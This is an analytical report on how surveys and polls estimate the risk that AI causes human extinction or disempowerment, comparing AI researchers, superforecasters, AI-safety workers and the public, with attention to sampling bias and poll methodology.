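Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety probably respond more often than others. Some of them wrote to ask whether their colleagues had been invited. To see how much they could affect the results, she uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The highest answer, "a great deal", was described as meaning that the subject had been a particular interest, and 10.3% chose it.

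Even if we remove all of them and make the extreme assumption that every one gave at least 5%, about 53% of the remaining respondents would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, so the median would remain at least 5%. The share who gave at least 10% is less robust. It would fall from 38% to about 31% if everyone removed had given at least 10%.

AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had barely thought about AI risk are unlikely to have answered the survey because of it, so this is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the 5%. Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", the median was 9%. Thinking about the arguments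 may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about them, and a single survey can't separate the two.

Respondents who had thought little about AI risk are the least likely to have taken part out of concern, but they are also the least likely to have a considered opinion, so we have less reason to treat their estimates as expertise. The comparison also leaves out people who didn't respond. A researcher who dismisses AI risk out of hand and deletes any email from an organisation that studies it doesn't appear in any group of respondents.

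Answers to other questions show that a large part of the sample held views that campaigners for an AI slowdown would dislike, which makes it less likely that the respondents were mostly activists. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 39% a faster one. Those who wanted "much faster" progress outnumbered those who wanted "much slower" by about three to one. The respondents may still have been more worried than their colleagues.

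### Objections to the questions and the funders

Dietterich also objected that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which some researchers doubt. Someone who thinks it impossible might accept the assumption for the sake of argument and report a 10% risk that they don't believe anyone faces. This is a fair objection to quoting the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes without the condition. But the three questions on extinction or disempowerment were about future AI advances in general, and their medians were no lower, so the assumption doesn't seem to have created the concern. Respondents may, however, have carried the assumption over from one question to the next.

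Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. The survey also asked about harms such as misinformation and inequality, and half the respondents got these questions before any that mentioned extinction. Of those who rated the spread of false information, 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of 11 scenarios.

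Grace largely agrees with him that the outcome was vague. Nobody knows how respondents divided their 5% between extinction and disempowerment. Some mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for a small part of the 5%. Reports like Business Insider's therefore overstated researchers' concern about extinction, even if the sample was perfectly representative.

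Mitchell also objected that the sampling frame left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics, whose authors she regards as part of the field. The checks on non-respondents don't address this objection, because AI Impacts invited those authors only if they had also published at one of the six venues. Leaving them out isn't a bias if the survey is meant to describe people who publish mainstream technical research, but it could be if the results are meant to represent everyone who studies AI.

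Other critics questioned the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American linked AI Impacts' funding to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Grace replied that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias while trying to produce it. Readers have to trust her account of her own motives. AI Impacts offers better reassurance by publishing the questions and anonymised answers, so anyone who suspects a slanted analysis can redo it. The funders' interests could still have influenced which questions AI Impacts chose to ask.

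People who write 5% may mean something much smaller. Grace answers that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of those answers stood for tiny chances too. This deals with people who rounded up from almost nothing, but it doesn't quite rule out Joshua Blake's guess that many used 5% for a small chance they couldn't quantify.

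Dietterich's broadest criticism was that most respondents hadn't done a careful risk analysis. Grace doesn't claim that they had, and doesn't regard their answers as reliable forecasts. She defends the survey as a test of the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and even a badly biased sample is good enough for that. About 1,030 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. If none of the non-respondents agreed, those 1,030 would still be more than 5% of all the researchers AI Impacts could reach.

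### Other surveys of researchers

A separate survey gives some reason to think that ESPAI overstates concern. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (20%) took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 2% in that survey, compared with 5% in ESPAI. A change in researchers' views doesn't easily explain the difference, because ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Differences in the rest of the questionnaire might help explain it. Fairly mild selection in either survey might also help, since a response ratio of just under 1.4 is enough to move ESPAI's median.

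In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. The similarity to the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance means little, because the questions differ. Someone who puts the risk at 3% could reasonably call it either plausible or implausible, and a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction or disempowerment. The survey had 327 participants, about 5% of a target population of 6,323, so selection could also have skewed the result more than in ESPAI.

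O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 50% more AI researchers than ESPAI, but according to AI Impacts only 4% of those contacted responded. By Meng's identity, the same correlation between opinion and responding would produce an error about twice as large at 4% as at ESPAI's 15%. AI Impacts also says that O'Donovan and colleagues didn't clearly explain how they chose whom to contact, and that they excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace, who heads ESPAI, has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the difference in response rates doesn't depend on her judgement.

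More recent results suggest greater alarm. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 35% preferred slower progress. Some researchers may have changed their minds since then, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because ESPAI's question was which pace would make respondents most optimistic, not which policy they favoured, and stopping wasn't an option.

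*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which panelists answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 AI experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things went on as usual. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, since competition between developers could contribute to several of the others, so the combined chance should be lower. The threshold for a catastrophe was also far lower than in ESPAI. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, about one eight-hundredth of the toll that defines an AI catastrophe in this report, or if it cost more than $100 billion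 without killing anyone.

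## Why do different groups of experts give such different numbers?

Forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. People at organisations that work on AI safety gave a median chance of 30% for a similarly grave outcome. ESPAI's 5% lies between the two. The two groups answered different questions, but the organisers also recruited them from very different places.

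### Superforecasters and experts in one tournament

The lower figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The others specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants forecast the same set of risks, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another, and the Institute paid bonuses for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median answers about AI from superforecasters and specialists were far apart.

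| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about eight times theirs for 2100, so part of the disagreement is about how soon AI could become that dangerous. The groups differ much less on whether an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. If we divide each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for catastrophe, both for 2100, the rough chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts.

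The experts had applied to take part, so they were not a random sample of their fields. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The tournament report, as quoted in reader comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, says that the sample drew heavily on the effective altruism movement. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

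AI risk is one of effective altruism's main causes, so many of the experts had probably heard the arguments for worrying about it, and perhaps accepted them, before they joined the tournament. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 42% of the AI experts had attended effective altruism meetups and that all of them put the risk of extinction above 3%. The group's median would reach 3% if only another 8% of the group, or about one in seven of the non-attenders, also gave estimates above 3%. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians could therefore have been just as wide even if the typical non-attender agreed with the superforecasters. The real effect was probably smaller, because effective altruists disagree about AI too, and the 42% describes experts on all the risks, not only AI.

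Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about nuclear war, which suggests a further cause. Experts put the chance that nuclear war will cause extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio was 7.9. Effective altruism is unlikely to explain the nuclear gap, because Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, puts the existential risk from nuclear war over a century at only 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. People who specialise in a danger may overrate it, or superforecasters may underrate any disaster that has never happened. Either habit would produce a gap on AI even without the influence of effective altruism.

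In the same discussion, a reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. This is plausible, because spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is more usual for superforecasters than for professors, but nobody has tested it by measuring participants' personalities.

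The superforecasters were also a selected group. Most had earned the title by ranking among the most accurate 2% in a contest about world affairs, in which questions resolved within a year or two. Over such short periods, people who expect little to change are usually right. That habit could lead superforecasters to underestimate the risks of a new technology, even if it makes them well calibrated about elections. Their record on AI questions is a better guide to whether this happens than their record in the contest.

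### A panel chosen by reputation

The Institute recruited more systematically for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey it began in June 2025. As Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain, the aim was to reach the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists for four professions:

- For computer scientists, they took the 200 most-cited authors in AI, 100 highly cited younger ones, and lead authors of the top-rated papers at two conferences.
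- For economists, they took the most-cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and the members of a standing panel of prominent American economists.
- For industry, they took contributors to the leading AI models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- For policy, they picked five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

The Institute later extended the lists of experts to find enough participants, and also invited people whom other invitees had recommended. Of the 4,013 people on the extended lists, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers, 8.5% for computer scientists and economists, and 3.5% for people in industry. Among superforecasters it was about 90%, with 60 of the 67 invited taking part. Nonresponse can therefore have distorted the superforecasters' answers only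 slightly, but it could have distorted the experts' answers much more.

ESPAI's organisers could not easily look up which invitees had ties to effective altruism. Murphy and colleagues checked whether such ties distorted the sample, counting anyone who endorsed the movement, had received its funding, worked for an organisation it funded, or worked on AI safety. By this broad definition, 14% of invitees had ties but 28% of respondents did, so people with ties were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as people without them.

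That is higher than the ratio of two that would have surprised Paul Christiano in the dispute over ESPAI. But people with ties to effective altruism aren't necessarily concerned about AI, and forecasting is popular in the movement, so some may have joined because they like forecasting. And even if 80% of people with ties and 30% of the others gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, doubling the first group from 14% to 28% of the sample would raise the overall share giving such an answer by only seven points.

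When Murphy and colleagues reduced the weight of these respondents to match their share of the invitees, the results hardly changed. This is good evidence about the first three surveys, which covered AI progress, its use in science, and its adoption by society. It may not apply to questions about catastrophe, because ties to effective altruism may be much more closely related to whether someone expects AI to kill a billion people than to how much electricity they expect it to use. The panel also underrepresented employees of the top AI companies, who build the most advanced systems. They made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

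The four professions gave similar forecasts on those early questions. This makes it less likely that economists and computer scientists differ about AI simply because of their training, at least when the same organisers recruit them in the same way.

### What the panel expects from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered mass harm. The mildest outcome in the survey was a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both see an even chance that it will come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. They most often expected it to come from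 errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts here, so their low estimates of extinction in the XPT don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The threshold is also so low that a single airliner crash could pass it, while an AI catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people. Someone can consistently think that passing the threshold is very likely and that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

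For an AI catastrophe, the Institute asked the panel to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecasts were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

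The experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the risk if progress is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe.

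Experts who expect different speeds of progress can therefore seem to disagree about the risk more than they do. Two people who accept every figure in the table would give 2% and 10% if one was sure of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. In the first LEAP survey, in 2025, the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance. If the risk under moderate progress lies somewhere between the two extremes, the panel's overall estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be between 4% and 8%. This calculation is rough, because it combines averages from one year with medians from another, and many experts have probably come to expect faster progress since.

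LEAP's experts gave 10% even when assuming rapid progress, which is lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. AI advanced enormously over the next four years, which should have raised estimates. The most likely explanation is that LEAP drew on a broader group, including many economists and think-tank researchers who had never specialised in existential risk, whereas the XPT attracted people willing to spend months on it.

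### People who work on AI risk

Estimates are highest among people who work on the problem. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four (38%) answered. They estimated how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median estimate was 20% for the first cause and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

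The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer gave a median of 70% on the second question, while those who named another organisation gave a median of 26%. People who had all chosen to work on AI safety therefore still disagreed widely, and an organiser could have changed the result by inviting more or fewer of MIRI's staff. But the five MIRI respondents don't fully explain the high average, because the mean would still be about 35% without them.

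Another survey of AI risk researchers from about the same time got much lower answers from an overlapping set of organisations. Its 75 respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the figures. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the first survey. The organisers also invited people from more institutions and offered a fixed list of answers, most of them at the low end. With samples this small, it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered.

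The MIRI researcher had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved safety problems would ruin the future. On the nearest question in the survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did. Some participants in the XPT made a similar error. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that those who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. People who work with worried colleagues may come to think that worry is more common than it is.

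The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody gave less than 5%. In ESPAI, by contrast, 42% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%.

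The summit question didn't mention AI, so the 25% also includes dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. One critic objected that the organisers invited people partly for their shared views, gave them essays by prominent members of the group, and then presented their answers as what the field's leaders think. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but doubted that the essays had much influence, since many attendees had formed their views long before.

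The table puts these groups side by side. The outcomes differ, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Group | How the organisers found people | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | past accuracy | extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | applications from specialists | extinction by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| ESPAI researchers, 2023 | papers at leading venues | extinction or disempowerment by AI | 5% |
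| LEAP experts, 2026 | citations, employers, staff lists | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% (slow) to 10% (rapid) |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | invitations to a meeting on existential risk | extinction or disempowerment, any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
| Safety organisations, 2021 | jobs in long-term AI risk | drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers want | 30% |

The median estimate is 10% or less in the groups that organisers chose for general achievement in forecasting, research or policy, and 25% or more in the groups they chose because members already worked on AI or existential risk.

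### Does worry come before the career or after it?

Specialists may give high estimates because worried people choose to work on AI risk, or because studying the arguments makes people worried. The second explanation would give outsiders much more reason to trust the specialists than the first would.

Most academic philosophers are atheists, but most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God. Atheists seldom conclude from this that the arguments for God are stronger than they look, because believers have more reason to choose the subject. Similarly, people who think AI risk is science fiction seldom choose to work on preventing it.

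The two explanations can both be true. Suppose that 1,000 students examine the case for AI risk and it convinces 100 of them. Half of the convinced students go into AI safety, along with 1% of the others. The field then has 50 members who accept the argument and nine who don't, so about 85% of specialists accept an argument that persuaded only 10% of the students who examined it. The arguments persuaded all 50 of the worried specialists, but a survey of the field would leave out the 891 students who examined the same arguments, weren't convinced and chose other work.

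Selection can also lower estimates. A student who finds the case for AI risk convincing may decide not to build AI, which leaves mainstream research to people who are less convinced. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this possibility in discussing ESPAI. If it is common, a survey of people who build AI will understate the concern among everyone who considered building it.

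Field found some support for the idea that knowledge leads to concern. The survey's 111 respondents rated their familiarity with AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Although most respondents worked in AI, 63% had never heard of this term or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others.

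Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and familiarity with instrumental convergence was almost unrelated to agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (0.09). The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, by far its most concerned group, use the vocabulary at work, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. As in ESPAI, people may also have read the research because they were already worried.

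The survey contained a better test. Field assigned each respondent at random to read one of four short texts, so prior worry couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Three were warnings: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy and one by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past the reading to the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment could therefore have detected a large, immediate change of opinion, but not the gradual effect of a year's study.

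Longer study hasn't persuaded the sceptics either. The two sides of the XPT barely changed each other's views in four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped to run the project, estimates that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. He says that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments but had converged very little. If the arguments persuaded most people who studied them properly, more of the sceptics should have changed their minds. But these people already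 had settled opinions, and newcomers may be easier to persuade.

### An audience before and after a talk

Newcomers did change their estimates at the Harvard event of March 2026, whose audience had arrived far more worried than ESPAI's respondents. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people used their phones to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

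Of about 180 people in the room, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the two answers for 89 of them. Among these, the median rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median's rise looks larger because the median can only move a whole range at a time. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

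| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern would make sense if the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them and repeating them adds little. But then people who already knew the arguments should have arrived more worried than newcomers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant relationship between familiarity and the estimates people gave beforehand. By the end, those already familiar tended to give lower estimates than newcomers, the reverse of what Field's correlations would suggest. There were only two self-described experts, so the fall in their estimates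 could easily be chance.

Self-selection may explain why the newcomers' estimates started so high. People who know little about AI risk are unlikely to spend an evening on a book with that title unless the idea already worries them, while people who have followed the debate for years may come just to hear a familiar speaker. The newcomers in the room would then be more worried than newcomers in general, which would hide any effect of earlier learning.

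The rise may have other causes. People who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may have felt expected to give a higher answer, although the poll was anonymous. No comparison group heard a different talk, nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the evening, and one of the study's two authors gave the talk. Missing answers are a smaller problem. If none of the 40 people who answered only beforehand had changed their minds, the average rise would still have been about four points instead of six.

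An hour of argument at the event raised the audience's average estimate by about six points, but that average had started 34 points above the ESPAI researchers' mean. Even if differences in wording and timing account for half of that gap, who attended still made a difference of about 17 points, nearly three times the effect of the talk.

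## What does random sampling of the public show?

Nobody has a complete list of AI experts, so anyone who surveys them must first decide whom to count. But pollsters can sample American adults from the US Postal Service's file of home addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. By drawing addresses at random, they can invite people whether or not they care about AI.

### Random panels and opt-in panels

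A probability-based panel is a group of people who agreed to take surveys regularly after a pollster contacted them through a random sample of addresses or telephone numbers. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, runs one called the American Trends Panel. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pew recruits its members. Pew posts a letter and an advance payment to randomly chosen homes and asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the person in the home who most likes taking surveys isn't always the one who answers. Before 2018 it dialled random landline and mobile numbers instead.

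People choose to join an opt-in panel. They sign up through adverts, email lists or a website and earn a small reward for each survey. Nobody knows how likely any given adult is to end up in such a sample, so the usual theory behind margins of error doesn't apply.

Even when people are invited at random, many don't reply. Of those Pew invited, 11% answered the recruitment survey, and 73% of these agreed to join its panel. By August 2024, 40% of those who had agreed to join were still active, and 91% of the members Pew then selected took its survey on AI. Together, these rates give an overall response rate of about 3%, well below ESPAI's 15%. But almost all of Pew's losses came when people decided whether to join or stay in a general-purpose panel, not whether to answer questions about AI. In the survey, 35% of adults thought AI extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within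 20 years. If the results had included the 551 selected members who are missing, and none of them had held this view, the figure would have been about 32%.

People who distrust pollsters may still be underrepresented in the panel. Pew weights the answers to match national figures on age, education, race, party, religion, internet use, volunteering and other traits, but this can correct for distrust only to the extent that distrust is correlated with those traits. Even so, the small Ipsos panel, recruited in a similar way, came much closer to the official vaccination figures than the huge Facebook survey.

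### Why quotas don't repair an opt-in sample

Opt-in pollsters commonly use quotas or weights to get the right proportions of men and women, and of young and old people. But 25-year-olds who sign up for paid surveys may not think like other 25-year-olds, and some respondents give a false age.

In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov, a company that surveys people online, reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), the poll was almost certainly wrong. *Researchers use online opt-in surveys all the time. Should they?* (2024) reports that when Pew put the same statement to a random sample, 3% of adults under 30 agreed. Opt-in polls can also misestimate more common opinions. WPXI, a television station, reported that 48% of young adults in an opt-in poll wanted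 abortion to be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 26% in a Pew survey and 27% in one by AP-NORC, which also uses a random panel.

Pollsters blame many of these errors on bogus respondents, people who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those who said they were under 30 said yes.

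Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of detecting bogus respondents among 11,114 opt-in respondents. One was to ask about things that almost nobody can truthfully claim. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up. Altogether, 18% failed at least one of four such checks.

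Mercer weighted the sample to match census figures on age, sex, education, race and region. Weighting can't correct for bogus respondents, because one who claims to be a young Hispanic man is counted as a young Hispanic man. Before any screening, 7% of all adults in the survey answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, as did 10% of those who said they were under 30 and 13% of those who said they were Hispanic. In an earlier Pew study with similar questions, the share in random panels was only 1% to 2%. If bogus respondents agree with whatever they read, they need to make up only about 18% of the supposed under-30s to raise agreement from a true 3% to 20%.

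Screening doesn't fully repair the sample either. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a voter register removed 64% of respondents and made the data worse, since most of those removed were genuine people who had declined to give their details. Trap questions worked much better, cutting the share who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%, but they made the survey's estimate of the 2024 election result less accurate. Without screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, when Trump had won by about two points. After the respondents caught by the trap questions were removed, Harris led by three. The bogus respondents had often said they voted for the winner, which masked how far the genuine respondents leaned towards Harris.

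### What people say about extinction

Many of the polls that ask directly about extinction by AI use opt-in samples. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,407 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to match the US population. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes". The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said zero. Many others gave much higher figures, so the median was 15% and the mean 26%.

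That median is three times the 5% that ESPAI's researchers gave for a broader outcome. Careless answers could have raised the public's mean, since random picks between 0 and 100 average 50. If a tenth of the sample answered that way, the mean among everyone else would still be about 23%, so carelessness on that scale wouldn't explain much. Rethink Priorities also removed people who failed either of two attention checks, although Mercer warns that many such checks miss most bogus respondents.

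In an earlier poll, in April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults how likely AI was to cause extinction and had them choose from words instead of numbers. Nine percent thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50. The two polls don't contradict each other, because someone who puts the chance at 15% may well call it "slightly likely".

More recently, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

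YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reported that by the end of 2024 the figure was 36% of 1,110 adults. That fall is too large to be sampling error in samples of these sizes. YouGov found that concern rose again in 2025. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned.

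Rethink Priorities asked a different kind of question in the summer of 2024, when it had 1,452 British adults on Prolific write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, had asked a similar open question, and about 11% of Dutch and 7% of American respondents named AI. When YouGov gave British people a list to choose from in 2023, 17% chose AI, even though respondents picked about two causes each instead of three. Some of them had probably never thought of AI as a cause of extinction until they saw it on the list.

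Polls with random samples have tended to ask about broader worries, such as whether AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 members of its probability-based panel in September 2026, and 64% thought it was, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. In May, 71% agreed in an opt-in poll by YouGov (2026).

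On a question like this, an opt-in poll can come fairly close to a random one, because bogus answers distort estimates of common opinions less than estimates of rare ones. If a tenth of respondents choose at random among three options, an opinion that 64% of people hold will show up as 61%, but one that 3% hold will double to 6%. Opt-in polls are therefore least reliable when they report that a small minority holds a startling belief, such as that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years.

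| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 US adults, opt-in | concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults, opt-in | extinction by AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults, opt-in | chance of extinction by AI by 2100 | median 15% |
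| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | 1,452 British adults, opt-in | three likeliest causes of extinction | 9% named AI |
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 5,410 US adults, random | major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% extremely or very likely |
| Jain, 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Labow, 2026 | 2,140 US adults, random | pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

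### The public and the experts

Pew put many of the same questions to AI experts in the autumn of 2024. McClain and colleagues listed everyone living in the US who had published or presented at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS, trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and FAccT and AIES, the ethics conferences that Margaret Mitchell had criticised ESPAI for leaving out. The list had 8,377 names, and 1,013 people (12%) completed the survey. Three-quarters of the respondents were men and 40% were students. Because nobody knows the true make-up of the field, Pew did not weight the answers and describes them as representing only the people who gave them.

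| Opinion | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm to humans within 20 years is extremely or very likely | 35% | 20% |
| Such harm is unlikely | 18% | 46% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
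| More worried that the government will regulate too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |

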